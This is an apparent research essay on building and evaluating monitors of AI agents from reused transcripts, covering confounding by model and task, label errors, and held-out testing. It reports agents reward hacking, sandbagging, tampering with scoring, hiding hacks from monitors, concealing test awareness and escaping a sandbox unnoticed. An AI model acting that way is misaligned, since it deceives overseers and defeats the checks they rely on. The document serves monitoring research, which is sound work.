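METR used editing more narrowly, making extra versions of MALT in which a language model had shortened the reasoning, made it vague, mixed in other languages or added irrelevant thoughts. Monitors did about as well on these as on the originals. But for the vague version, for example, METR instructed the model to keep any statement about sabotage. The result is evidence that monitors can handle an odd style of reasoning, but it doesn't show how they would do if an agent concealed its intentions.

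### What the monitor scores on MALT measure

The monitors METR tested on MALT were ordinary language models with a short prompt. Each read a transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR set the false positive rate at 5%, roughly the share of runs its staff have time to review during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

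The reward hacking figures come from natural examples. The sandbagging figures mostly measure how well a monitor detects sandbagging that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was instructed to do, and METR describes many of these examples as obvious. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might be much subtler.

Hiding the agent's reasoning had little effect on the detection of reward hacking in MALT, but removing all commentary in Terminal Wrench nearly halved the share of hacks caught. The way the hacking was elicited may explain the difference, since agents told to hack probably discuss it more, and a monitor then loses more when that discussion is removed. The evidence is thin, though, because only 45 of MALT's reward-hacking runs include visible reasoning, and the two studies also differ in their monitors and benign transcripts.

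Monitors missed some obvious cases. In one run the agent plainly tampered with its own scoring, but the monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a 0, with an explanation that the agent had made only legitimate improvements. During an evaluation of GPT-5, METR used other methods to find several obvious hacks that its monitors had not flagged. METR expects better prompts and more capable monitors to help.

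The headline figures also come from an easier problem than operators face. METR tested each monitor only on benign runs and runs containing the behaviour it was meant to detect, leaving out runs with other misbehaviour. When METR included those runs, false positives increased because monitors for reward hacking also flagged sandbagging, and vice versa.

METR concludes that a good score on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. It is not sufficient because the natural examples are few and lack variety, the elicited ones may be unrealistic, and some sandbagging may leave no sign in a transcript, as when an agent convincingly imitates a weaker model. It is not necessary because some of the labelled behaviours, such as reasoning about the task, can be harmless, and a useful monitor might ignore them.

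### Holding natural examples back for testing

Developers can limit these problems by using elicited, planted and edited transcripts to build a monitor and keeping the natural ones for the final test. They then have to avoid using the natural transcripts in any earlier decision, including the choice of prompt and threshold. Otherwise they will have fitted the monitor to the few cases meant to test it.

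Leaving out a whole dataset, like leaving out a scaffold, is a stricter test than a random split. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Training raised the AUROC on MALT from 0.88 to 0.94 but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.73 on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks with exploitable scoring rules. Even the improvement on MALT is weak evidence about natural hacking, because many of the positive examples taken from MALT were elicited.

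Natural test sets give less certain estimates because they contain fewer examples. If a monitor catches 87% of 98 natural hacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from about 79% to 92%. If the developer uses half the hacks for tuning and tests on the other 49, the interval widens to between 75% and 94%. If a monitor catches 78% of 1,505 elicited runs, the interval is 76% to 80%, but that precision applies only to runs elicited in the same way.

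The intervals for natural hacks are probably still too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent and 44 of the 98 hacks are by one model, OpenAI's o3. Halving their width would take about four times as many examples, or roughly 300 more hacks. At GPT-5's rate of 2.3%, that would require about 13,000 new runs.

Natural test examples also inherit the bias of the search that found them. To estimate what the search missed, someone must review a random sample of the runs it did not flag. This is slow when misbehaviour is rare. If the search had missed hacks in 1% of those runs, a reviewer would need to read 1,000 transcripts to find about ten.

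## Which models and tasks the transcripts come from

All of MALT's elicited sandbagging runs are by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a classifier trained to separate them from the benign runs could score well by learning to recognise that model. It might then flag Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honest runs and miss sandbagging by other models. This is called confounding, where a third factor (here, the model that wrote the transcript) varies with the label and can be mistaken for the behaviour. Tasks can also be confounders, because some are easier to cheat on.

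For MALT, this risk is inferred from the dataset's composition rather than from a measured failure. The prompted monitors that METR tested had not learned from MALT's labels, and telling them which model had written each transcript did not change how well they detected sandbagging. This is mildly reassuring about prompted monitors, but a classifier trained on the labels could learn the association.

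### How recognisable a model is

A classifier can learn a model's style only if the model has one, and there is strong evidence that models do. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents. The two agents in each pair used the same scaffold but different models, and their success rates were within one percentage point of each other. The comparison covered six aspects of how each agent worked, such as how many actions it took and how much of its time it spent exploring the code. Every pair differed clearly on at least two of the six, while two halves of the same agent's runs differed that much in only 6.4% of comparisons.

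Some models are more recognisable than others. In Oderinwale's data, 60% of Claude 4's transitions between actions were from reading one file to reading another, about five times the usual rate. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were the hardest agents to tell apart. Confounding is therefore more likely when the positive examples come from a model with unusual behaviour.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 100 positive examples and 100 benign transcripts from two models.

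| | Positive | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 |
| Model B | 10 | 90 |

A classifier scores each run only by which model produced it, giving 1 to model A and 0 to model B. Its AUROC is the share of the 10,000 possible pairs of one positive example and one benign transcript in which the positive example scores higher, with a tie counting as half.

| Positive example by | Benign transcript by | Pairs | Result | Credit |
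|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | Correct | 8,100 |
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tie | 450 |
| B | B | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tie | 450 |
| B | A | 10 × 10 = 100 | Wrong | 0 |

The credits add up to 9,000, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. But within each model, all 900 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the classifier cannot tell that model's honest runs from its dishonest ones.

The calculation works for any yes-or-no feature. If a share $a$ of the positive examples and a share $b$ of the benign transcripts have the feature, the correct pairs and half the ties come to

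$$\text{AUROC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac12\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=\tfrac12(1+a-b)$$

In MALT, one such feature is whether a transcript includes the agent's reasoning. METR chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly because its reasoning was visible, and 4,426 of the 10,919 runs have visible reasoning. If these include all the elicited runs, then $a=1$ and $b$ is about 0.31. A classifier that checked only for visible reasoning would then reach an AUROC of about 0.85 on sandbagging.

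*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a run solved its task, using 9,191 coding runs by six systems. The classifier used 12 features of each run, such as the number of steps and average message length, and had an AUROC of 0.69. The systems' success rates ranged from 15% to 43%. Those rates and the number of runs per system imply that a classifier given only the system that produced each run would have had an AUROC of about 0.65.

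None of the 12 features directly identifies the system, but message length and the mix of actions could reveal it. Banerjee and Raichura tested the classifier on random held-out runs, so its training data included runs by all six systems. Much of its apparent ability to recognise successful behaviour may therefore come from recognising systems that often succeed. Calculating AUROC separately for each system would show how much.

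This could affect the study's main finding too. Banerjee and Raichura use explanations of the classifier's predictions to measure how consistently each system behaves, with a score of 1 meaning that all of a system's runs look alike. The two Claude models and GPT-4o scored between 0.77 and 0.83, while three Llama models scored below 0.09. The gap disappeared when they compared the 12 features directly. They take this to mean that the explanations contain the behavioural signal. The classifier may instead have partly learned to recognise the systems, producing a characteristic pattern of explanations for each one.

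### Easy tasks, hard tasks and cheating

A task's wording and file names appear throughout a transcript, so a classifier can identify the task at least as easily as it can identify the model. In BaitBench, whose tasks contain planted shortcuts, agents hacked one task in 16.3% of runs and another in 82.5%. In a dataset with equal numbers of runs on those two tasks, about 84% of the hacks but only 17% of the benign runs would come from the second task. By the formula above, a classifier that used only the task's identity would have an AUROC of 0.83.

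Pooling tasks of different difficulty can also reverse a finding about behaviour. Suppose agents solve an easy task in 90 of 100 runs and a hard one in 10 of 100. On the easy task, successful runs average 12 steps and failed runs average 10. On the hard task, the averages are 42 and 40. Successful runs are longer on both tasks, but in the pooled data they average 15 steps and failed runs average 37. Banerjee and Raichura cite a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção in which the usual link between long runs and failure largely reversed after the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

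Banerjee and Raichura therefore redid their comparison using only repeated attempts at the same task. The gap between the systems narrowed but did not close, with the Claude models scoring 0.81 and 0.56 and the Llama models between 0.31 and 0.35. Task mix therefore can't be the whole explanation. Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge that a difference in scaffold could still explain the remaining gap, since all the Llama models ran in SWE-agent. The restriction also reduced the usable data. GPT-4o had 116 runs, but only four tasks had the three or more attempts that the comparison required.

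### Comparing like with like

The same idea gives a better measure for monitors. Instead of comparing each positive example with every benign transcript, one compares it only with benign transcripts from the same group, where a group is a model, a task, or a combination of the two. If group $g$ has $n_g^+$ positive examples and $n_g^-$ benign transcripts, and the monitor's AUROC within it is $A_g$, then

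$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_g n_g^+\,n_g^-\,A_g}{\sum_g n_g^+\,n_g^-}$$

*hacktrace* uses a measure of this kind, with each programming problem as a group. In the two-model example, only 1,800 of the 10,000 pairs contain two runs by the same model, so the pooled AUROC mostly compares runs by different models. A monitor with a mediocre AUROC of 0.70 within each model could reach 0.94 overall by always scoring model A's runs above model B's.

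Bercovich and colleagues report their monitor's AUROC separately for each model that did the hacking, and conclude that models hack in different styles, some of which are easier to detect from actions alone. This breakdown removes confounding by model only if each model's hacking transcripts are compared with benign transcripts from the same model. Otherwise, the monitor could still score higher by recognising which model produced a transcript.

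A model's identity can be evidence of misbehavior, but only if the dataset reflects how often each model misbehaves. If one model cheats ten times as often as another in ordinary use, it is reasonable for a monitor to flag its runs more often. In MALT, however, the link between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and sandbagging exists because METR chose that model. Operators also usually know which model is running, and need the monitor to identify which of that model's runs to read.

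A within-group AUROC leaves out any group that lacks either positive examples or benign transcripts. For MALT's elicited sandbagging, a within-model comparison would use only runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it wouldn't measure how well a monitor detects sandbagging by the other 20 models. A within-group AUROC also doesn't show whether one threshold suits every model. A monitor could rank each model's runs perfectly but score all of model A's honest runs above all of model B's dishonest ones. Any threshold would then either flag every run by A or miss every dishonest run by B. Reporting each model's false positive rate at the chosen threshold would reveal this problem.

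The measure detects confounding in a test, but a classifier trained on unbalanced data will still learn from the imbalance. One remedy is to discard runs until each model has as many positive examples as benign transcripts. In the example, that leaves 10 of each per model, or 40 of the original 200 runs. Another is to keep all 200 runs and give each run in the two larger cells a weight of 1/9. The effective sample size is then 72, which is more than 40 but still far below 200. Neither remedy is possible for MALT's elicited sandbagging, which has no examples from a second model.

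### Holding out tasks, models and time periods

As with scaffolds, the weakness of a random split is that the training and test sets share models and tasks. Which models or tasks to leave out of training depends on how the operator will use the monitor.

Someone who will monitor a familiar model on new work should hold out whole tasks for testing. Near copies of a task can still end up on both sides of the split. Quan and colleagues checked their splits for prompts that appeared on both sides, but only for exact matches, so they would have missed a reworded version of the same task. MALT's 403 tasks belong to 86 families of related tasks, so holding out whole families is safer. The public part of MALT has only 30 families, so a test set of one-fifth of them would have six, and the result could depend heavily on which six were chosen.

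Holding out each model in turn tests whether a monitor will work on a new model, but the test is weaker if related models stay in the monitor's training set. Oderinwale found that agents behave most alike when their models came out around the same time or when one was trained on another's output. SWE-agent-LM-32B, which was trained on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed from it in behaviour about half as much as other pairs of models differed from each other. Holding out SWE-agent-LM-32B while keeping Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the training set therefore shows little about how the monitor would work on an unfamiliar model.

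These tests are noisy when the behaviour is rare. In MALT, holding out o3 would leave only 54 of the 98 natural hacks for training. The other 20 models average fewer than three hacks each, which is far too few to estimate a true positive rate for any one of them.

Holding out models and tasks together is harder still. Suppose the test set uses a fifth of the models and a fifth of the tasks, and the training set can include none of them. If runs and hacks are spread evenly across models and tasks, 64% of the runs go into training and 4% into the test set, which would contain about four of 98 hacks. The analyst has to drop the other 32%, because they pair a training model with a test task or the reverse.

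A time split trains a monitor on transcripts from models released before a certain date and tests it on transcripts from models released after it. This comes closest to how developers use monitors, because they build them from the transcripts they have and apply them to models that don't exist yet. The model's release date matters more than the date of the run, because evaluators often rerun old models for comparison. Moving the cut-off forward a few months at a time shows how quickly performance falls as the training data gets older, though new tasks or a new harness may also contribute to a fall.

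Testing on unfamiliar agent models matters most for small trained classifiers, which are the most likely to rely on a model's quirks. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a classifier with 14 million parameters that matched a leading language model's AUROC at about a ten-thousandth of the cost per transcript. Its training data came from three agent models, and the paper lists performance on others as untested. The classifier also relied mainly on the agents' reasoning, the part of a transcript whose availability varies most between models. When it was trained on actions alone, its AUROC was 0.76.

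Quan and colleagues held out a whole dataset. Holding out a dataset does not isolate the effect of a new model, because the tasks and harness usually change too, and some of the models may also appear in the other datasets.

### How transcripts age

Badertdinov and Golubev ran successive versions of Claude Opus and GPT on the same 110 tasks in the same generic scaffold and held reasoning effort constant within each family.

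| Model | Actions per run | File reads that select lines with `sed -n` | Edits made by a Python script | Test runs in quiet mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 6.9% | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.8 | 58.8% | 4.6% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.2 | 61.0% | 4.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 | 57.7% | 7.7% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 | 53.6% | 55.1% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2 | 87.4% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
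| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 | 76.4% | 72.1% | 99.4% |

The changes are abrupt and follow no simple trend. Opus runs got shorter for two releases and then returned to their old length, while GPT runs nearly halved in length in one release. Reading selected lines of a file went from unusual to routine between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a monitor that treated it as unusual would have become outdated.

A change of settings can matter as much as a new model. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to extra high increased its actions per run from 24.2 to 43.4. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code inspected its work after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at extra high effort. Analysts who know the model but not the effort setting could mistake an effect of the setting for a trait of the model.

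Models also change in what they write about their own conduct, which can affect a monitor more directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the clearest measurement. In a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that caught exactly the hacks a model mentioned would have gone from catching 89% to catching 64%, even though hacking became more common. The figures show how far this kind of training can shift a model's reasoning, but they don't describe how Gemini 4 Argon behaves, because the run was not part of any production model.

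How often models mention being tested also changes from one model to the next. In one variety of MALT's elicited sandbagging, METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage only evaluation tasks, so its reasoning includes passages about whether the task is an evaluation. A classifier could learn to treat such passages as a sign of sabotage. That would have been reasonable for a model that seldom raised the subject unprompted, and Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of test awareness at 1–2%.

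It would be a poor guess for some newer models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), summarises the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If those deliberations appeared in the transcripts, the classifier would flag nearly every run. The 96% and Hobbhahn's 1–2% come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how fast awareness has grown.

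Models can also become more aware of tests while mentioning them less. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anyone who compared the two models by searching their transcripts for mentions of testing would wrongly conclude that awareness had fallen.

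This affects findings about models' behaviour as well as findings about monitors. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. A low rate of misbehaviour in an old archive may therefore not hold for a newer model, even on the same tasks, if the older and newer models differ in how often they suspect they are being tested.

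The AI Security Institute has also tested a monitor on successive models. According to 凤凰网科技, the monitor watched agents try to break out of a simulated sandbox and could read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for the models tested before it. The rate was 32% for another recent model, which the institute identified only as DERWENT. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. Newer models may be better at escaping, so the rise does not show how much more the monitor is missing.

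## When labels made for one question are used for another

Even if the harness, models and tasks match the new use, the labels may have been made to answer a different question. A patch that passes SWE-bench's hidden tests may have been copied from the version history, and one the agent wrote itself may still not be good enough for a maintainer to accept. A "failed" label is as easy to misread as a "passed" one. Researchers have measured several of these mismatches.

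### Failed runs that broke no rule

In τ-bench Airline, a simulated customer asks an agent to change or cancel bookings. The agent has to follow the airline's policy document, and a grader checks the agent's work against an answer key. Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty after checking them by hand. They had first searched runs by 13 models for tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Nine of the faulty tasks had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

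Their score measures how reliably an agent succeeds. If an agent solves task $i$ in $c_i$ of $n_i$ attempts, the score estimates the chance that five attempts in a row would all pass, averaged over $T$ tasks:

$$\text{pass}^5=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\binom{c_i}{5}\Big/\binom{n_i}{5}$$

The average across models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The other 25 were faulty, so the average on those must have been about 1.6%.

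Some of that rise would have happened even if the tasks were sound, because dropping tasks that agents nearly always fail raises the average. The evidence that these tasks were faulty comes from the manual check. A separate manual review by Amazon agreed with it on 41 of the 50 tasks.

The nine tasks that conflict with the policy are the most dangerous to reuse. Suppose a developer wants examples of agents breaking company rules and collects the failed runs. In some of these tasks, the answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent that refused would be labelled a failure and included, while one that broke the rule would be labelled a success and left out. A monitor trained on those runs to detect rule-breaking would learn to flag agents for following the policy.

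### Passing the tests and being merged

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives old runs a new label. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR took patches that five models had written in SWE-bench Verified runs, which the research group Epoch AI had archived. Four active maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 of the patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

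The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some rejected patches only broke the project's style conventions, but others failed to fix the bug or broke other code.

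The new label can also change comparisons between models. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus's patches. Much of Opus's improvement came from replacing patches that failed the tests with patches that passed but were badly written. METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly over time than test scores, but it considers this evidence weak.

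The agents in the study had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as a human developer usually would, so they may still be capable of writing acceptable ones. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may be different for current models. Anyone who uses "passed" to mean "good enough to merge" still needs a new check of this kind.

### Attempted and successful shortcuts

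A label for cheating can also cover either all attempts or only those that succeed. An agent that deletes a failing test has tried to cheat, but it gains nothing if the remaining tests still fail. *hacktrace* measures what happens when a monitor learns only from successful cheating. Its dataset has 173,561 transcripts of one small open model, Qwen3-8B, solving programming problems in up to three rounds. The model could edit the visible tests in one version of the task and only read them in the other. Twelve hidden tests per problem showed whether a solution worked.

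Both prompts told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only prompt added that printing the expected outputs would count as success. The "shortcut" label therefore marks behavior that the prompts invited but the designers did not want, so it would be wrong for a study of disobedience.

GPT-5.4 judged the final files and the test results. For a transcript $\tau$, let $A(\tau)$ mean that the files contain a shortcut, and $G(\tau)$ that the solution passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The two labels are

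$$y_{\text{attempt}}=\mathbf{1}[A(\tau)],\qquad y_{\text{success}}=\mathbf{1}[A(\tau)]\,\mathbf{1}[G(\tau)]$$

The team trained several small classifiers on each label. Two used Qwen's internal activity as it wrote its answer. A third used that activity after the model had been given the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", and a fourth used only the words in the final files. The table gives AUROCs computed within each problem for the version with editable tests.

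| What the monitor reads | Trained on attempts, tested on attempts | Trained on attempts, tested on successes | Trained on successes, tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity, strongest signals | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Internal activity, averages and last token | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Internal activity after the honesty question | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
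| Words in the final files | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

An AUROC of 0.15 is far worse than chance, meaning that monitor usually ranked an attempted shortcut below an honest run on the same problem. In the training data with editable tests, only 294 of 11,003 attempted shortcuts had succeeded, so the success label marked 97% of them as benign.

Another possible explanation was that the monitors had seen too little test tampering, since nearly all the successful examples came from the read-only version. To test this, the team retrained two monitors on the editable version alone, with 294 positive examples under each label. When trained on attempts, the monitors detected attempts with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.99. When trained on successes, they scored 0.44 and 0.18 on the same task. Removing the failed attempts from the benign examples raised the success-trained scores only to 0.51 and 0.65, so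 the mislabelled benign examples explain only part of the problem.

The wrong label did much less harm in the read-only version, where about 80% of the attempts in the test data had succeeded. Some monitors trained on successes were still worse at recognising failed attempts, but the best ones were barely affected. The harm from a substitute label therefore depends partly on how often it differs from the right one.

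However, attempts are not always the better label. Estimating how much cheating inflated a pass rate requires identifying the successes, and monitors trained on attempts were mediocre at that.

### Positives that the first screening missed

The team's own labels initially had a similar fault. To save money, they sent the judge only transcripts in which the agent had passed the visible tests or changed them, and they skipped any with a solution shorter than 20 characters. They labeled all the others benign. When they audited these transcripts, they found failed attempts to hard-code answers, as well as runs in which the agent had emptied the test file and written no solution.

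Judging those groups in full added 8,413 positive examples to the 25,860 that the screening had found, so the screening had missed about a quarter of the final total. The errors were also systematic. Two monitors trained on the original labels ranked the emptied-test transcripts below honest failures, with AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.20, because such transcripts were labeled benign in their training data.

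The dataset still contains 36,661 transcripts that nobody has judged individually, but the team found only 5 shortcuts in a random sample of 901 of them. A human annotator, helped by a language model, agreed with the final labels on 97% of 305 transcripts. Five of the nine disagreements were over edits to the test file that the annotator did not consider shortcuts.

### Transfer to runs without the permissive prompt

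Because the prompt invited cheating, these transcripts might have been useless for detecting uninvited cheating. To find out, the team removed the permissive wording and reran the model. The shortcut rate fell from 22% to 0.9% (37 of 4,000 runs) when the tests were read-only, but rose from 16.3% to 19.5% when the model could edit them. Being able to edit the tests apparently affected the shortcut rate more than being told to pass at any cost.

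The monitors worked on both sets of new runs without retraining, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 1.00. With read-only tests and a threshold chosen on the original data, the monitor that reads the strongest signals caught 73% of the 37 shortcuts (about 27) and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the honest runs (about 4). That is very good for such rare behaviour, though 37 examples give only a rough estimate. With editable tests, it caught 82% of the shortcuts and flagged 3.0% of the honest runs.

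This is a success for elicited data, but only the prompt changed, while the model, problems and scaffold stayed the same. The team also tried the monitors on solutions that a different Qwen model had written for another set of programming tasks. The same monitor's AUROC fell to 0.63, while a variant that combined the signals differently reached 0.92. No one could have predicted from the original results which of the two would transfer better.

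### Using the monitor as a training penalty

A monitor's score can also become part of the reward when developers train a model, which is a more demanding use because the model adapts to it. In this experiment, Qwen earned

$$\text{reward}=R-\lambda\psi$$

where $R$ is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. All the training used the read-only version and its permissive prompt.

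Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the passing solutions were cheats, depending on the training set-up. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, monitors that read the model's internal activity as it wrote cut this to 1% to 5%. Honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.

A small penalty did not deter cheating. At $\lambda=0.5$, 81% of passing solutions were still cheats, even though the monitor detected the cheating accurately. It gave passing cheats an average score of 0.88, so a typical one still received a reward of $1-0.5\times0.88=0.56$, compared with about −0.08 for a run that failed.

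The word-based monitor failed for another reason. In the original read-only test data, 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment. When the team used this monitor as the penalty, Qwen largely stopped writing such comments and went back to cheating. The monitor's AUROC on the model's new solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, while a monitor of internal activity that was not used in the training still caught 96% of the cheats. A classifier that does well on an archive may rely on a habit the model can easily drop.

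The missing labels mattered here too. When the penalty came from the honesty-question monitor trained on the first, incomplete labels, only 6% of attempts late in training were honest passes, and the model mostly submitted empty files. When the same type of monitor was trained on the completed labels, 26% were honest passes. One possible reason is that the first screening had labelled every transcript with a nearly empty solution as benign, so the model could avoid the penalty by submitting nothing.

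### What wrong labels do to a false positive rate

Label errors also distort the measurements people make with an archive. At the estimated error rate of 6%, about 494 of the 8,229 unreviewed "benign" runs in METR's *MALT* (2025) are mislabelled, compared with 103 known reward hacks.

Let $e$ be the share of "benign" transcripts that are really positive. A monitor with true positive rate $T$ and false positive rate $F$ will appear to have a false positive rate of

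$$F_{\text{measured}}=(1-e)F+eT$$

For a monitor that catches 87% of hacks and flags 5% of benign runs, this gives a measured false positive rate of $0.94\times0.05+0.06\times0.87$, or 9.9%, about twice the true rate. A monitor that flagged 5% of all runs at random would have a measured rate of 5%, so it would look better than both this monitor and a perfect one, whose measured rate would be 6%. The problem is hard to see in the AUROC, which would fall only from a true value of 0.96 to about 0.93.

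These figures assume that every mislabelled run is a reward hack and that the monitor catches those hacks as often as known ones. Both assumptions are probably too strong, because METR's 6% also covers other behaviours and hacks missed in the original search may be harder to spot. If the monitor caught only half of the missed hacks, its measured false positive rate would be 7.7%.

Setting a threshold on such data is risky for the same reason. An operator who allows a measured false positive rate of 5% can flag 411 of the 8,229 runs. If all 494 mislabelled runs were hacks, a perfect monitor would flag 411 of them and miss the other 83, and the operator would count all 411 correct flags as false alarms.

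One can solve the equation for $F$, but the answer depends heavily on the error rate. A measured rate of 9.9% implies a true rate of 6.7% if 4% of the labels are wrong, and 3.2% if 8% are. METR tests monitors only on reviewed runs, which avoids the calculation but leaves just 1,014 benign transcripts.

### Relabelling for the new question

When the old label doesn't fit, the transcripts may still contain enough information for a new one. Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles for analysing logs that work well as a procedure for relabelling. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed pipeline with example code.

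The analyst first decides what the label is for. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know whether the airline agents would hold to the policy when customers pushed back, which the pass rate does not measure. They used 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer presses for an exception.

The next step is to check that the transcripts contain the evidence needed to assign the label. For the airline question, this evidence is the policy, the customer's messages and the agent's tool calls. Labeling reward hacking also requires the full instructions.

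The third principle is to write a rubric and have people validate it. The analyst reads sample transcripts and narrows a broad question into specific conditions. In the airline study, a run counted as giving in to persuasion only if the policy forbade what the customer wanted, the customer pressed for it, and the agent then did it. Cancelling the wrong booking by mistake did not count. To validate the rubric, people should label transcripts that nobody used to refine it.

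Finally, the analyst compares the new labels with the outcomes. If nearly all the reward hacking occurs in failed runs, it has hardly inflated the pass rate, although a developer building a monitor for attempts still needs those runs. In the airline comparison, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same score for passing five times in a row, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in to a persistent customer.

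Violations are often rare, so human reviewers checking a model judge usually oversample the transcripts it flagged. The raw results then overstate the share of violations the judge catches. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that look for faults such as ambiguous answer formats. Reviewers confirmed 20 format problems in their sample, and GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of them, or 70%. But each unflagged transcript in the sample represented many more that nobody had read, and weighting the sample to match the full set lowered the estimate to 25%.

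Checking enough transcripts takes a lot of work. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if human graders catch 80% of violations, they need to grade about 75 transcripts and find none to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. Measuring what share of violations a judge catches takes around 100 confirmed violations. If one transcript in ten has a violation, someone would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many.

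### Do model judges bring back the same problem?

Most relabelling at this scale depends on language models. Kirgis and colleagues address the objection that a judge following a complicated rubric through a long transcript can make the same kinds of mistakes as the original grader. Checking the judge with another judge could go on forever, and it costs money that could pay for more runs.

They reply that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read transcripts competently, because looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They claim only that the judge's labels add useful information for less than the cost of new runs, not that the labels are perfect.

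The results from Mohl and colleagues support this reply for some questions but not others, and it is most convincing when the transcript itself contains the answer. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, with a false positive rate of 14%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of the tool failures. Judging those failures often required knowing how the designers meant the benchmark to work, which the transcript did not show. GPT-5.4 also wrongly flagged ordinary customer conversations in another version of τ-bench as leaks of information the agent should not have had.

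Human labels end the regress of checking one judge with another, but they have errors too. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, and two manual reviews of τ-bench disagreed on nine of 50 tasks. In the test by Mohl and colleagues, reviewers could see the judges' verdicts while grading, which may have made the judges look more accurate. The human check still provides an estimate of the judge's error on the new question, which the old label lacked.

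Transcripts are easier to relabel when the original labels record separate facts instead of a single verdict. In 150 of the read-only transcripts in *hacktrace*, the agent took a shortcut but its solution also passed the hidden tests. The team recorded the shortcut separately from the test results, so these runs can count as positive in a study of attempted cheating and negative in a study of successful cheating without being reread.

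## Monitors trained or tested on reused transcripts

A developer who builds a monitor from old transcripts chooses the data, trains a classifier or writes a prompt for an existing model, sets a threshold, reports the monitor's accuracy, and runs it on new agents. Each step relies on the old and new runs being alike in some way.

| Step | What has to carry over |
|---|---|
| Choose transcripts | The forms the behaviour takes, and the kinds of run it occurs in |
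| Train or prompt | The features that separate positive examples from benign transcripts |
| Set a threshold | The scores themselves as well as their order |
| Report accuracy | The true and false positive rates, and often the prevalence |
| Apply to new runs | The way agents act, even if the monitor can now interrupt them |

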